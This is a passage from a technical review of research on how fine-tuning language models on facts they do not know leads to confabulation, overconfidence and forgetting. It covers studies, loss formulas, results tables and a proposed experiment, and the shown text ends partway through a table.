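Even this kind of training can make a model lose facts it knew. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models on MaybeKnown facts alone and then regraded all the facts. Qwen2-7B could no longer produce 9% of its HighlyKnown facts by greedy decoding, while LLaMA3-8B lost only 1%. Qwen also became able to answer 3% of its Unknown facts at least some of the time, and LLaMA3 8%, although neither model had trained on them. Some facts change grade by chance whenever a model is retested, but after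 retesting the model without fine-tuning, Li and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning accounted for a significant part of the changes.

Gekhman and colleagues also took a training set in which half the questions were unknown to the model and changed the answers to those questions to "I don't know". The model trained on this set attempted 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. Overall, it answered 36% of all questions correctly and 22% incorrectly, and left 41% unanswered, compared with 43% right and 57% wrong for the model trained on the true answers. More training no longer lowered accuracy on the questions it attempted.

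### Facts the model has seen but stores poorly

Expert answers often contain facts that the model saw a few times in pre-training and learned only weakly. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) tested whether fine-tuning on such facts also makes a model less accurate in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*.

Obscure facts tend to have unusual answers, which complicates the comparison. An earlier paper with a similar title, *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction from Language Models* (2023), had reported that fine-tuned models name rare entities from their training set too often. Ghosal and colleagues therefore kept the answers the same. They took questions about countries, sports and occupations whose answers were "USA", "soccer" and "actor", and divided them by how popular the subject's Wikipedia page was. The popular half includes a question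 about which country Chrysler is in, and the unpopular half includes the same question about a place called Robinson. They then tested the models on questions with other answers.

The model trained on popular subjects got 44.5% right and the model trained on obscure ones got 37.4%. Both beat the base model, which got 20.1% with a plain prompt. The model still learned to answer questions in the required form from demonstrations about poorly stored facts, but it learned less well.

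Ghosal and colleagues explain the gap with a simplified one-layer network. To answer "What is Edwin Wallock's occupation?", the network can draw on what it stores about Wallock, or it can use the word "occupation" alone and give a common occupation such as "actor". Attention weights control how much each part of the question contributes. One training step changes them as follows:

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_{KQ}} \propto (s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})\left(\phi(s)\phi(p_r)^\top - \phi(p_r)\phi(p_r)^\top\right)$$

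$W_{KQ}$ holds the attention weights, and $\phi(s)$ and $\phi(p_r)$ are the vectors for the subject's name and the question wording. The numbers $s_{\text{rel}}$ and $p_{\text{rel}}$ measure how strongly the name and the wording, respectively, point towards the right answer. If the network stores little about Wallock, $s_{\text{rel}}$ is smaller than $p_{\text{rel}}$, so the first bracket is negative and attention moves from the name to the wording. Every occupation question shares that wording, so the network also attends less to the names of people it stores more about. Training on well-stored facts has the opposite effect.

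As predicted, a real Llama model attended less to the subject after training on obscure facts. The accuracy gap was also small for the most popular test subjects and grew as less popular ones were included, as expected if strongly stored facts can survive some loss of attention.

Over the full datasets, training on the better-known half beat training on the lesser-known half by about 4 points on EntityQuestions, 6 on PopQA (another set of short factual questions) and 7 on multiple-choice history questions. In a smaller experiment in *Towards a Holistic Evaluation of LLMs on Factual Knowledge Recall* (2024), LLaMA-7B also did best after training on known facts, less well after training on a mixture and worst after training on unknown facts.

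Ghosal and colleagues still found a gap after tuning early stopping separately for each dataset. Gekhman and colleagues found unknown facts harmless at the early peak, but they made a different comparison. They removed the unknown facts without replacing them, whereas Ghosal and colleagues in effect replaced poorly stored facts with better-stored ones. When Gekhman and colleagues instead compared training on Unknown facts with training on MaybeKnown facts, they also found a gap at the early peak, of 6 points. Much of the loss under early stopping therefore comes from missing the benefit of training on better-known facts. Some of it may still be damage from the lesser-known facts, because Llama scored 58.8% on the history questions after training on the whole dataset and 61.4% after training on the better-known half alone.

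Ghosal and colleagues count wrong answers without sorting the test questions by whether the base model could answer them. Their figures therefore include both errors caused by forgetting and errors the model would have made anyway.

### Overconfidence about people the model has never seen

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) come closer to measuring confabulation. They trained a small network of 44 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 64,000 invented people, with details such as each person's birthplace, university and employer. Because they had invented the people, they knew exactly which ones the network had encountered.

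For a stranger, the best a network can do is to give each birthplace a probability equal to how common it is among people in general. Its average loss is then the entropy of those frequencies, which Zucchet and colleagues call the no-knowledge baseline. If $P$ is the true distribution of birthplaces and $p$ the network's prediction for a stranger, the average loss is

$$-\sum_a P(a)\log p(a) = H(P) + D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, p)$$

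The first term is the baseline. The second is zero when the predicted probabilities match the frequencies and positive otherwise, so a loss above the baseline shows that the network gives some answers more probability than their frequencies justify. Suppose four towns are equally common. A network that gives each a probability of 0.25 has an average loss of 1.39. If it gives one arbitrary town 0.7 and the others 0.1 each, it is still right a quarter of the time, but its average loss rises to 1.82.

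The network's loss on people outside its training data rose above the baseline shortly after it began to learn facts about the people in that data. The perfect imitator in Gao's argument guesses with accurate probabilities, but this network became overconfident during pre-training, before any fine-tuning. It was still less confident about unfamiliar people than about those it had learned, so it retained some internal sign of what it knew.

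Zucchet and colleagues then fine-tuned the network on biographies of new people. Within about a hundred steps, its loss on the original people rose sharply, but it learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the collapse worse. Replay, which mixes biographies of the original people back into the training data, reduced the final damage but did not prevent the initial collapse. The collapse didn't occur when the fine-tuning data covered people the network had already seen. In one such run, accuracy on rarely seen people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%.

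The early collapse may not happen in larger models. PaLM 2-S still answered 95.6% of HighlyKnown questions correctly at its early peak, even when it was fine-tuned only on facts it did not know. Zucchet and colleagues' network is tiny by comparison and was trained on biographies, with no questions or instructions. Their experiment is good evidence that overconfidence and forgetting can arise without a question-answering format, but weak evidence about how fast they would appear in an assistant.

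### Answers from a model that knows more

In the experiments above, the researchers chose the facts. *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis* (Wee and Baghdadi, 2024) instead varied who wrote the answers, which is closer to a model imitating an expert. The learner was LLaMA 7B, and the writers were LLaMA 7B itself and the larger LLaMA 13B. Each writer answered trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset. Its correct answers were used as demonstrations, and its wrong answers were replaced with "I don't know". Because this allowed the learner to abstain, a wrong answer on a new question is a reasonable measure of confabulation.

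Wee and Baghdadi tested the learner on 17,524 new questions after each of five passes. On average, it gave 125% more wrong answers when trained on the larger model's data. Even so, only 8.5% of its answers were wrong, up from 4.0%, because both versions abstained on about half the questions.

Summed over the five tests, training on the larger model's data produced 3,937 more wrong answers but also 3,935 more right ones. The two versions score about the same if a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, but imitating the larger model made the learner worse if wrong answers lose more.

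The design also leaves the cause unclear. The larger model knew more, so its data contained fewer examples of "I don't know", and the learner may have copied that lower rate. This would fit Gao's argument that an imitator answers as often as its teacher does, but it would not support Schulman's account, in which the harm comes from the particular answers the learner did not know. Testing Schulman's account would require both datasets to contain the same number of abstentions.

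### Longer answers

Most of these experiments use answers of a few words that state a single fact. An expert's answer to an ordinary request may run to several paragraphs, with one unfamiliar date among explanation, advice and facts the model knows. Most of the tokens then train the model on something other than the unfamiliar fact, and nobody can grade the whole answer as simply known or unknown. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that SLiCK would need to be adapted for long text and that filtering has not been tested on it. Becker and colleagues' test on crowd-written instruction data is closer to this case.

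Porwal, S and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Hallucinations in Domain-Adapted Large Language Models*, used longer answers. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7b-chat with four passes over 1,260 question-answer pairs about a software library called Lamini. The reference answers to their test questions averaged 48 words, and the model's answers averaged 86. GPT-4 graded 18.4% of the model's answers as wrong or only partly right and another 37.8% as correct but with extra details. One wrong answer was that the library could process audio and video, which it was not designed to do.

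The test questions closely resembled the training questions, so Porwal and colleagues also checked what the model had learned about 39 individual functions. The model correctly described 20 of the 23 whose names suggest what they do, such as "add_data", but only 3 of the 16 with less helpful names. It then failed to name any of those 3 when given a description of the task, so the reported retrieval rate of 0% for such functions is based on three cases.

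These errors are confabulations about the new subject. Porwal and colleagues did not test whether the model lost older facts or compare it with a model trained on familiar material. They also started from a chat model that had already had other training. Their results agree with the finding that fine-tuning is a poor way to add facts, but don't establish that the new facts made the model less accurate elsewhere.

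### How many passes it takes

In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found the harm after three passes through the fine-tuning data, which they describe as a typical schedule, so it is not limited to runs as long as 50 passes. They invented 3,000 people with four attributes each, taught Qwen2.5-1.5B the attributes of 2,000 of them through further pre-training, and left the rest unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about all four attributes. When the fine-tuning facts for one attribute were all unknown to the model, its accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half for people it had already learned about. Accuracy also fell on real facts from EntityQuestions that the model knew.

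This is factual forgetting again, and it may be larger here because the model had only recently learned about the invented people. Dang and colleagues got similar results when they trained on real facts, and they checked their main findings on models of up to 32 billion parameters.

The loss of accuracy depended on the mix of known and unknown facts as well as the number of unknown ones. When Dang and colleagues replaced a growing share of one attribute's facts with unknown ones and kept the rest, accuracy fell slowly until unknown facts dominated, then steeply. When they removed the remaining known facts, even a small number of unknown ones did severe damage. Including unknown facts scattered across many subjects may therefore be fairly safe, but introducing a wholly unfamiliar subject, such as a company's internal products, is riskier.

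The harm also depends on wording. In a version with longer, step-by-step answers, accuracy fell by 25.6% on the task with the unknown facts, but by only 6.7% on a task that had the same meaning and shared fewer words with it. Demonstrations written by many people on many topics vary far more than "Where is X located?" repeated hundreds of times, so the harm should spread less among them.

Real fine-tuning runs sometimes last long enough to risk this loss of accuracy. InstructGPT was trained for 16 passes over its data, well beyond the 5 to 10 at which PaLM 2-S peaked. Human ratings were the reason for training that long, but they would not reveal a loss of facts unless the raters checked. Gekhman and colleagues add that early stopping may work less well when the data mix many tasks, since each has its own best stopping point. A single pass over millions of varied demonstrations is different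 because the model may see an unfamiliar fact only once. Developers could gauge their risk by asking the fine-tuned model the questions from its training set that the base model couldn't answer. If it now answers many of them correctly, they have more reason to check whether it has forgotten other facts.

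## Is the cause a learned habit of guessing or damage to stored facts?

Suppose a base model correctly places Milan in Italy, but after fine-tuning it places Milan in Greece. Training may have taught the model a habit of naming a plausible country regardless of the question. Or it may have changed what the model stores about Milan, either because new facts took up limited space or because a similar new fact interfered with the old one. The distinction matters because developers could correct a habit by changing the answers in the demonstrations, but to prevent damage they would have to limit how training changes the model.

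Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues compare these explanations in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. The explanations can all be partly true, but they predict different patterns of error.

| Explanation | Questions the model could never answer | Questions it used to answer | What should make the harm worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of answering | More guesses and fewer abstentions | Little change, unless the habit spreads to them | More demonstrations that answer unknown questions, whatever names they contain |
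| Limited capacity | No clear prediction | Losses across all kinds of fact | More new facts, especially in a nearly full network |
| Interference | No clear prediction | Losses mainly among facts similar to the new ones | Closer resemblance between new and old facts |

### Wrong answers resemble the unfamiliar training answers

The best evidence for a habit comes from Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They call a question unfamiliar if the base model does badly on it even after seeing a few solved examples. During fine-tuning, the model has little stored information that would help it match each unfamiliar question to its answer. It can still lower its loss by learning a single distribution of answers for all of them, which Kang and colleagues call a "blind guess":

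$$P_{\text{unf}} = \arg\min_{P} \sum_{(x_i, s_i) \in D_{\text{unf}}} L(P, s_i)$$

$D_{\text{unf}}$ is the set of unfamiliar training examples, $s_i$ is the target for question $x_i$, and $L$ is the training loss. $P$ doesn't depend on the question. Under the SFT loss, the best blind guess matches the frequencies of the answers, so if 30% of the unfamiliar examples have the answer "France", it gives "France" a probability of 0.3. Kang and colleagues predicted that a model would use the same distribution for unfamiliar new questions. This guess is cruder than the perfect imitator's in the chapel example, which used whatever the model knew about that chapel.

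They tested the prediction by fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on two training sets from MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. In the first training set, the correct answers were spread evenly across the four letters. In the second, they were spread evenly for familiar questions, but were half B and half C for unfamiliar ones. Both fine-tuned models favored the correct letter on familiar test questions. As the test questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions approached 25% for each letter, while the second model's approached 50% B and 50% C.

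Damage to stored facts can't easily explain this result. The base model did badly on these questions, so there was little stored knowledge to damage, and the two models' training data differed only in the answer letters for unfamiliar questions.

Kang and colleagues then used open trivia questions from TriviaQA and trained three models:

- One model saw the true answer to every question. It gave more and more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar.
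- Another saw "I don't know" as the answer to every unfamiliar question. It increasingly abstained on unfamiliar test questions and still answered most familiar ones correctly.
- The last saw "I don't know" equally often, but attached to questions chosen at random. Its responses didn't vary with how familiar the question was.

Comparing the last two models avoids a problem in Wee and Baghdadi's experiment, where the two training sets contained different numbers of abstentions. The training sets for these two models contained equal numbers, so the difference in results must come from which questions were paired with abstentions.

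The same pattern appeared under reinforcement learning. Kang and colleagues gave a model 2 points for a right answer and −3 for a wrong one. When abstaining also scored −3, the model guessed on unfamiliar questions, and when abstaining scored 0, it abstained. Both policies make sense because a random choice among four letters averages $0.25 \times 2 - 0.75 \times 3 = -1.75$ points, which is better than −3 but worse than 0. Kang and colleagues also found the pattern in reward models.

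The evidence is weaker on what the model guesses when a question has no fixed options. On TriviaQA, Kang and colleagues sorted responses only into right, wrong and "I don't know", so they did not show that the wrong names followed the frequencies in the training data. The guesses there probably also depend at least partly on the question, since a model asked for a birthplace will rarely name a record label.

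In *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already been trained as an assistant, on the question-answering dataset HotpotQA. Afterward, the model was much less likely to abstain when a question had no valid answer. But a simple linear classifier could still separate answerable from unanswerable questions using the model's internal activations. Classifiers fitted before fine-tuning also worked afterward, so the activations still encoded the difference in largely the same way.

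Only 60 training steps on data that included "I don't know" answers restored much of the lost behavior. Shi and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning had impaired the model's ability to express ignorance but not its internal sign of it. The probes support this conclusion better than the quick recovery does, because 60 steps might be enough to teach abstention from scratch. But many of the test questions rest on false premises or mention things that don't exist, so the probes may partly detect odd questions, which wouldn't help with an ordinary question about an obscure town.

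### Accuracy falls most when new names resemble old ones

Kaplan and colleagues used SLiCK to select facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B reliably knew and facts it did not, then fine-tuned the model on 8,000 of each. Its accuracy on known facts outside the training set reached 93% in the first one or two passes through the training data, then fell by about 15 percentage points as it learned the unknown facts. When the researchers left out the unknown facts, accuracy stayed at about 96%. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B ended 11 to 12 points lower with the unknown facts than without them.

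To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and assigned each one a real country at random. In one version, the places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. In the other, they had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". Both versions asked which country each place was in, so only the names differed. The model learned all the new facts in both.

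Accuracy on held-out known facts fell by 39 points from its peak with a million invented place names, but by only 0 to 4 points with random identifiers at every scale from a thousand facts to a million. Replacing the real country labels with invented countries or random codes made little difference, as the loss was still 38 to 41 points for invented place names and 4 for identifiers.

Kaplan and colleagues also made intermediate names by replacing one or two pieces of each invented name with pieces of identifiers. They trained on 10,000 facts of each kind. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between the base model's last-layer representations of the new names and those of real cities, before fine-tuning.

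| New names | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Invented names, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Invented names, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Invented names | 0.71 | 10.3 |

Limited capacity can't explain the gap between names and identifiers, because a million facts contain the same amount of information whether the places have names or identifiers. But the experiment provides little evidence about a network close to its storage capacity, because a million labels drawn from roughly 200 countries amount to about 8 million bits, or 0.005 bits for each of the model's 1.5 billion weights.

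The result also counts against a habit that spreads to every question equally. Both versions gave the model the same practice at answering questions about unfamiliar places, yet only one did much harm. However, a habit could spread mainly to similar questions. In the Ren and Sutherland formula, $\mathcal{K}$ controls how much training on one prompt affects the model's response to another, whether the model is learning a fact or a way of responding. A model that had learned to guess about Bergadena might also guess about Milan, but not if it had practiced guessing only about Loc_fcfb46ee. The fact that harm depends on resemblance therefore doesn't show that the training changed stored facts rather than teaching a habit.

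Another of Kaplan and colleagues' results is hard to explain by interference from new facts. They fine-tuned a model only on facts it already knew very well, then tested it on WeaklyKnown facts, which it had produced only occasionally before fine-tuning. Accuracy on these fell from about 16% to between 4% and 5%. When the training data also included unknown facts, accuracy was about 14%. Kaplan and colleagues suggest that practice on well-stored facts may teach a way of retrieving answers that works badly for weakly stored ones, which would be a learned habit other than guessing.

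### How learning one fact can change the answer to another

Kaplan and colleagues explain interference with an associative memory, a simple model that stores pairs of items in a single matrix. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, a vector that represents the name inside the network, and each answer $y$ has an output vector $u_y$. The matrix adds up the stored pairs, and the score of an answer depends on how well it matches what the matrix returns for that key:

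$$W = \sum_{x} u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top, \qquad s_y(x) = u_y^\top W k_x$$

Here $f(x)$ is the stored answer for subject $x$. The model gives the answer with the highest score. If the keys were all at right angles to each other, each key would retrieve only its own answer, but keys for similar names point in similar directions.

A training step on a new fact, with subject $x_j$ and answer $a_j$, adds another pair to the same matrix. Its effect on the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $x_h$ is

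$$\delta_y = \eta\, \langle u_y,\, u_{a_j} - \bar u_j\rangle \cdot \rho_{jh}, \qquad \rho_{jh} = \langle k_{x_j}, k_{x_h}\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u_j$ is the average output vector under the model's current prediction. The first factor shows how strongly the step favors answer $y$. The second, $\rho_{jh}$, is the overlap between the two keys, and it controls how much of that push reaches the old subject.

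For example, suppose "Italy" scores 2 points more than "Greece" for Milan. Training on Bergadena raises the score of "Greece" by 3 points for Bergadena itself. If the overlap with Milan is 0.7, the score of "Greece" for Milan rises by 2.1 and overtakes "Italy". If the overlap is 0.1, it rises by only 0.3 and the answer stays correct. (The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out any change in the score of "Italy".)

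Over many new facts, these pushes add up. On Kaplan and colleagues' estimate, the model is more likely to forget an old fact when this ratio is small:

$$r_h = \frac{m_h\sqrt{d}}{\eta\sqrt{S_h}}, \qquad S_h = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \rho_{jh}^2$$

Here $m_h$ is the old answer's lead over its nearest rival, $d$ is the dimension of the keys and $M$ is the number of new facts. Forgetting should increase with the number of new facts and their overlap with the old one, and decrease as the old answer's lead grows. The last prediction fits their finding that accuracy fell from its level before fine-tuning by about 21 points on MaybeKnown facts and 13 on HighlyKnown ones.

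The formula gives the right order for the four kinds of name, but it can get the order wrong when both the number of facts and the similarity change. A million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 give $S_h$ a value of at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000. Ten thousand invented names can't bring it above 10,000, even if every overlap is 1. The identifiers should therefore do more harm, but they caused a drop of about 4 points, compared with 10.3 for the invented names. The measured similarities therefore can't be the overlaps in the formula.

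One possible reason is that all the representations share a large common component. This component would raise every similarity, but its effect on the answers could largely cancel out when the new facts are spread evenly over many countries. Kaplan and colleagues present their account as qualitative. They assume that the keys stay fixed during training and that no two new facts have the same answer. The second assumption doesn't hold for places assigned to a limited list of countries.

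### Two ways to reduce forgetting

One of Kaplan and colleagues' remedies is to update only the attention layers, which move information between positions in the text, and freeze the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and appear to store many of the facts. In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B learned only 1% of the unknown facts this way, compared with 95% under ordinary SFT. It still answered 95% of the known training questions correctly, and its final accuracy on held-out known facts was 93%, compared with 78% under ordinary SFT. This suits developers who want the model to learn a style of answering but not the facts in the demonstrations. However, updating all of the attention layers' matrices didn't prevent forgetting in the two larger models, so Kaplan and colleagues had to update just one matrix in each attention layer.

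The other remedy, self-distillation, lets the model learn new facts while discouraging other changes to its output. They first train the model for one pass on known facts, so that it learns the question-answering format, and save a frozen copy as the teacher. They then continue training on both known and unknown facts with an extra penalty. Leaving out a temperature setting, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(p_{\text{teacher}} \,\|\, p_\theta\big)$$

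where the second term measures how far the model's token probabilities have moved from the teacher's, and $\lambda$, set to 1, controls its weight. With this loss, the model learned 93% of the unknown facts and its accuracy on held-out known facts fell by only about 2 points from the peak. Methods that restrict changes to the weights themselves did much less well, with final accuracy between 78% and 84%, compared with 91% for self-distillation.

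A further test suggests that competition between answers causes the harm. Kaplan and colleagues applied the penalty only to the teacher's 76 most probable tokens at each position, and it worked about as well as the full version. When they applied it to 76 random tokens instead, accuracy fell by about 10 points, as it did under ordinary SFT.

They also tried both remedies on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions with model-written answers. They had another model turn factual statements in the data into short test questions. The table gives the share of responses that a judge model rated above reference answers on the AlpacaEval benchmark after four passes through the data. It also gives accuracy, after five passes, on facts the base model could already recall.

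| Training | Responses preferred (%) | Known facts answered correctly (%) | Change from before training (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 50.5 | 79.5 | −2.6 |
| Self-distillation | 52.3 | 85.2 | +3.1 |
| Attention only | 47.2 | 86.0 | +4.3 |

The judge preferred 38.8% of the model's responses before training. Ordinary SFT ended 7.4 points below the best accuracy any of the three runs reached, compared with 1.7 for self-distillation and 0.9 for attention-only training. The results agree in direction with the main experiment, but the test has only 229 factual questions, so the 2.6-point loss under ordinary SFT is six questions. Preference scores also vary by one or two points between runs. Ordinary SFT reached the best accuracy, 86.9%, after three passes, so stopping there would have preserved facts as well as either remedy.

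Neither remedy is designed to stop a model from guessing. An attention-only update can still teach the model to answer every question. The teacher in self-distillation was trained only on questions with answers, so staying close to it doesn't train the model to abstain. Kaplan and colleagues didn't test how either remedy affected abstention.

### Facts that are hidden but not erased

A model may still store a fact that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. In *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a model on one task and then another, and accuracy on the first fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within 150 steps. They then retrained the model for one pass on half of the original data and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered there too, although the retraining hadn't included those facts, so the model must have kept much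 of the information while losing the ability to use it.

Dang and colleagues found something similar when they fine-tuned models on unknown facts about invented people. They first trained a model entirely on unknown facts, then finished with a small set of known ones. When the known facts made up 20% of the training data, accuracy on other known facts came close to that of a model trained only on known facts. Mixing the same examples throughout training worked less well. Finishing with known facts also helped with attributes that the final set didn't cover. If training on unknown facts had erased the test facts, a final set that didn't contain them could not have restored them.

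Dang and colleagues attribute the errors to attention. Models trained on unknown facts attended less to the name in the question, as Ghosal and colleagues had found with obscure facts, and accuracy fell along with attention. To test whether the change in attention caused the errors, they added a penalty that kept the outputs of the attention layers close to their original values. Accuracy improved on questions about the attribute with unknown facts and on real facts from EntityQuestions, but on the real facts, attention to the name fell even further. The attention layers therefore seem to matter, but the amount of attention to the name can't be the whole explanation.

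Their experiments also show that the loss of accuracy depends more on shared wording than on shared meaning. Training on unknown facts lowered accuracy by 16.6% on tasks with similar wording but a different meaning, such as asking whether a birth year is even instead of odd, and by 6.7% on tasks with the same meaning in different words.

This is hard to reconcile with Kaplan and colleagues' results on identifiers. "Which country is Loc_fcfb46ee located in?" differs from the question about Milan only in the name, yet training on identifiers did very little harm. Shared wording doesn't seem to be enough to cause the harm when the names are very different. Kaplan and colleagues describe the invented names as having "semantic" overlap with real places, but they created those names by recombining pieces of real ones, so the harm may depend on shared spelling as much as on shared meaning.

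Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, give an account of how facts can become hidden. They also use an associative memory, but divide each key into a part common to all facts and a part specific to one:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

The vector $\mu$ is the common part, $e_i$ is the specific part, and $\alpha$ sets how much the keys share. If the new answers all come from one region of the vocabulary, the updates push every fact's internal representation in the same direction, at a speed proportional to $\alpha$. The old facts keep their positions relative to one another, but the model now favors the kind of answer it has been learning. If the new answers are spread across the vocabulary, the common push largely cancels out, while changes specific to each fact build up more slowly and do lasting damage.

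Palit and colleagues tested the idea on a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B. They fine-tuned it on documents about invented people and tracked its accuracy on facts it could already recall. Accuracy on these old facts dropped while the model had learned almost none of the new ones, recovered as it learned them, and then slowly declined. In a separate run on real products whose manufacturers the model couldn't identify, accuracy on the old facts didn't recover. The researchers then removed the largest direction of change from each weight matrix, and the model could again recall most of the old facts in both runs. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect.

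On this evidence, some of what looks like damage to stored facts behaves more like a habit. A shift toward recent training answers, regardless of the subject, resembles Kang and colleagues' blind guess, although nobody has shown that they are the same. The slower loss is closer to the interference that Kaplan and colleagues describe. In their experiment the new answers were spread over many countries, so any shift shared by all subjects should have been small. They also found that the representations of known subjects moved relative to one another, as one would expect from the slower kind of damage.

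### An experiment to separate guessing from forgetting

The main results of Kang and colleagues and Kaplan and colleagues concern different kinds of test questions, though the two groups appear to disagree about the cause. Kang and colleagues found their clearest effects on questions the base model couldn't answer. Kaplan and colleagues scored only questions the model answered correctly before fine-tuning, so their score measures forgetting. If a model kept every fact it knew but started inventing a country for every obscure town, its score wouldn't change. The near-zero forgetting with random identifiers therefore can't rule out a habit of guessing on questions whose answers the model never knew.

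Gekhman and colleagues' test doesn't settle the question either. Replacing the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know" prevented the later fall in accuracy, but it removed both the guessing that the model could imitate and the new facts that could interfere with stored ones.

A better test would combine Kang's control over the answers with Kaplan's control over the names. Researchers would start with a model that correctly answers questions about some real places and says "I don't know" about the rest. They would train one copy on invented place names and another on random identifiers. Half of the new places in each set would be in Greece, and the rest would be assigned to other countries at random. They would then test both copies on real places outside Greece, reporting results separately for places the original model answered correctly and places where it said "I don't know."

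| Measurement | If the model has learned to guess | If similar facts interfere |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about places it knew | Mostly Greece, the most common training answer | Often the country assigned to the most similar invented names |
| "I don't know" about obscure real places, after training on identifiers | Becomes less common | Changes little |

If the invented names closest to "Milan" happen to be assigned to Portugal, a model that guesses from the overall frequencies would usually choose Greece for Milan, while interference would favor Portugal. The random assignment matters because it leaves the model no general rule to learn, such as "Italian-sounding places are in Portugal".

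The copy trained on identifiers is a more direct test of the habit. If it still answers correctly that Milan is in Italy but no longer answers "I don't know" about obscure towns, it has learned to guess without losing stored facts. If it still abstains, then training it to answer some unfamiliar questions doesn't make it answer all of them, though training on some names may still make it guess about similar ones.

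Finally, the researchers could apply Zheng and colleagues' test to the places that a copy now gets wrong, by briefly retraining the copy on other known places. If it again answers "Italy" for Milan, it still had the fact but had lost access to it. If it doesn't, training may have erased the fact, or the retraining may have been too brief to restore access.

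## Does the model pick up the expert's confident manner without the expert's knowledge?

Mostly yes. A model learns the expert's tone, layout, length and lack of hedging from far less training than it needs to learn what the expert knows. To see why, split an answer into its manner $m$ and the facts it states, $c$. Its log-probability then splits too:

$$\log p_\theta(m, c \mid x) = \log p_\theta(m \mid x) + \log p_\theta(c \mid m, x)$$

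The expert's manner is much the same in every demonstration, so one general change to the model can raise the first term for all of them, while raising the second term requires a separate change for each fact.

Suppose 1,000 demonstrations each plainly state a different fact that the base model doesn't know. The base model gives a plain statement a probability of 0.5 and each fact a probability of 0.01. Learning to always answer plainly lowers the total loss by $1{,}000 \times \ln 2$, or about 693. Learning one fact perfectly lowers it by $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, so the change of manner lowers the loss as much as learning about 150 facts. Learning all 1,000 facts would lower the loss further, but that takes much longer.

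### Raters and benchmarks disagreed

In early 2023, developers were fine-tuning small open models on ChatGPT's answers, and some claimed their models nearly matched ChatGPT. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this approach in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They fine-tuned GPT-2 and LLaMA models with up to 13 billion parameters for one pass over up to 150 million tokens, mostly from ChatGPT conversations that people had posted online.

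About 70 crowd workers then compared the models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated about 70% of the imitation models' answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on Natural Questions, a benchmark of factual questions on which ChatGPT scored 31, the 13-billion-parameter model's score fell from 20 to 15 after training, and the 7-billion-parameter model's fell from 17 to 10.

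The table shows how closely the answers resembled ChatGPT's in style. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt.

| Feature of the answers | Before training | After 20M tokens | After 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains a list when ChatGPT's does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Contains a summary paragraph when ChatGPT's does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
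| Has an authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The model's tone matched ChatGPT's after 20 million tokens, but its use of lists took longer. In one example, the model explained a reinforcement learning method in ChatGPT's style, with an overview, a list and a closing summary, but the content was completely wrong. Gudibande and colleagues think crowd workers without specialist knowledge or much time miss such errors.

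The falling scores don't prove that the models lost facts, because Natural Questions requires an exact match and a chatty answer can fail even if it contains the right name. When the researchers trained the larger model on 6,000 short question-answer pairs in the benchmark's own style, also written by ChatGPT, its score rose to 27. It is safer to conclude that adding general imitation data made the models sound more like ChatGPT without making their answers more accurate.

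The argument about repetition applies to human experts too, but the effect may be smaller. ChatGPT's responses are about as consistent in style as the work of a single author, and OpenAI had already shaped their tone with preference training. The 40 contractors who wrote for InstructGPT probably varied more in tone and layout, which would give a model a less consistent style to copy. But they would still have shared the habit of stating what they knew or had looked up without hedging.

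### What training changes in an answer

Ghosh, Evuru and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at the Limitations of Instruction Tuning*, looked at which parts of an answer change. They used both human-written and model-written demonstrations, and compared full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, with low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes each weight matrix $W$ that it adapts and learns a small correction to it:

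$$W' = W + BA, \qquad B \in \mathbb{R}^{d \times r},\quad A \in \mathbb{R}^{r \times d}$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, but with the rank they used, $r = 8$, its correction has only 65,536 trainable numbers.

The experiment compared a fine-tuned model's prediction for each token in its answer with the base model's prediction from the same preceding text. It measured the difference as KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions agree. The ranges cover a small and a large training set.

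| Model and training | First 5% of each sentence | Rest of the sentence |
|---|---|---|
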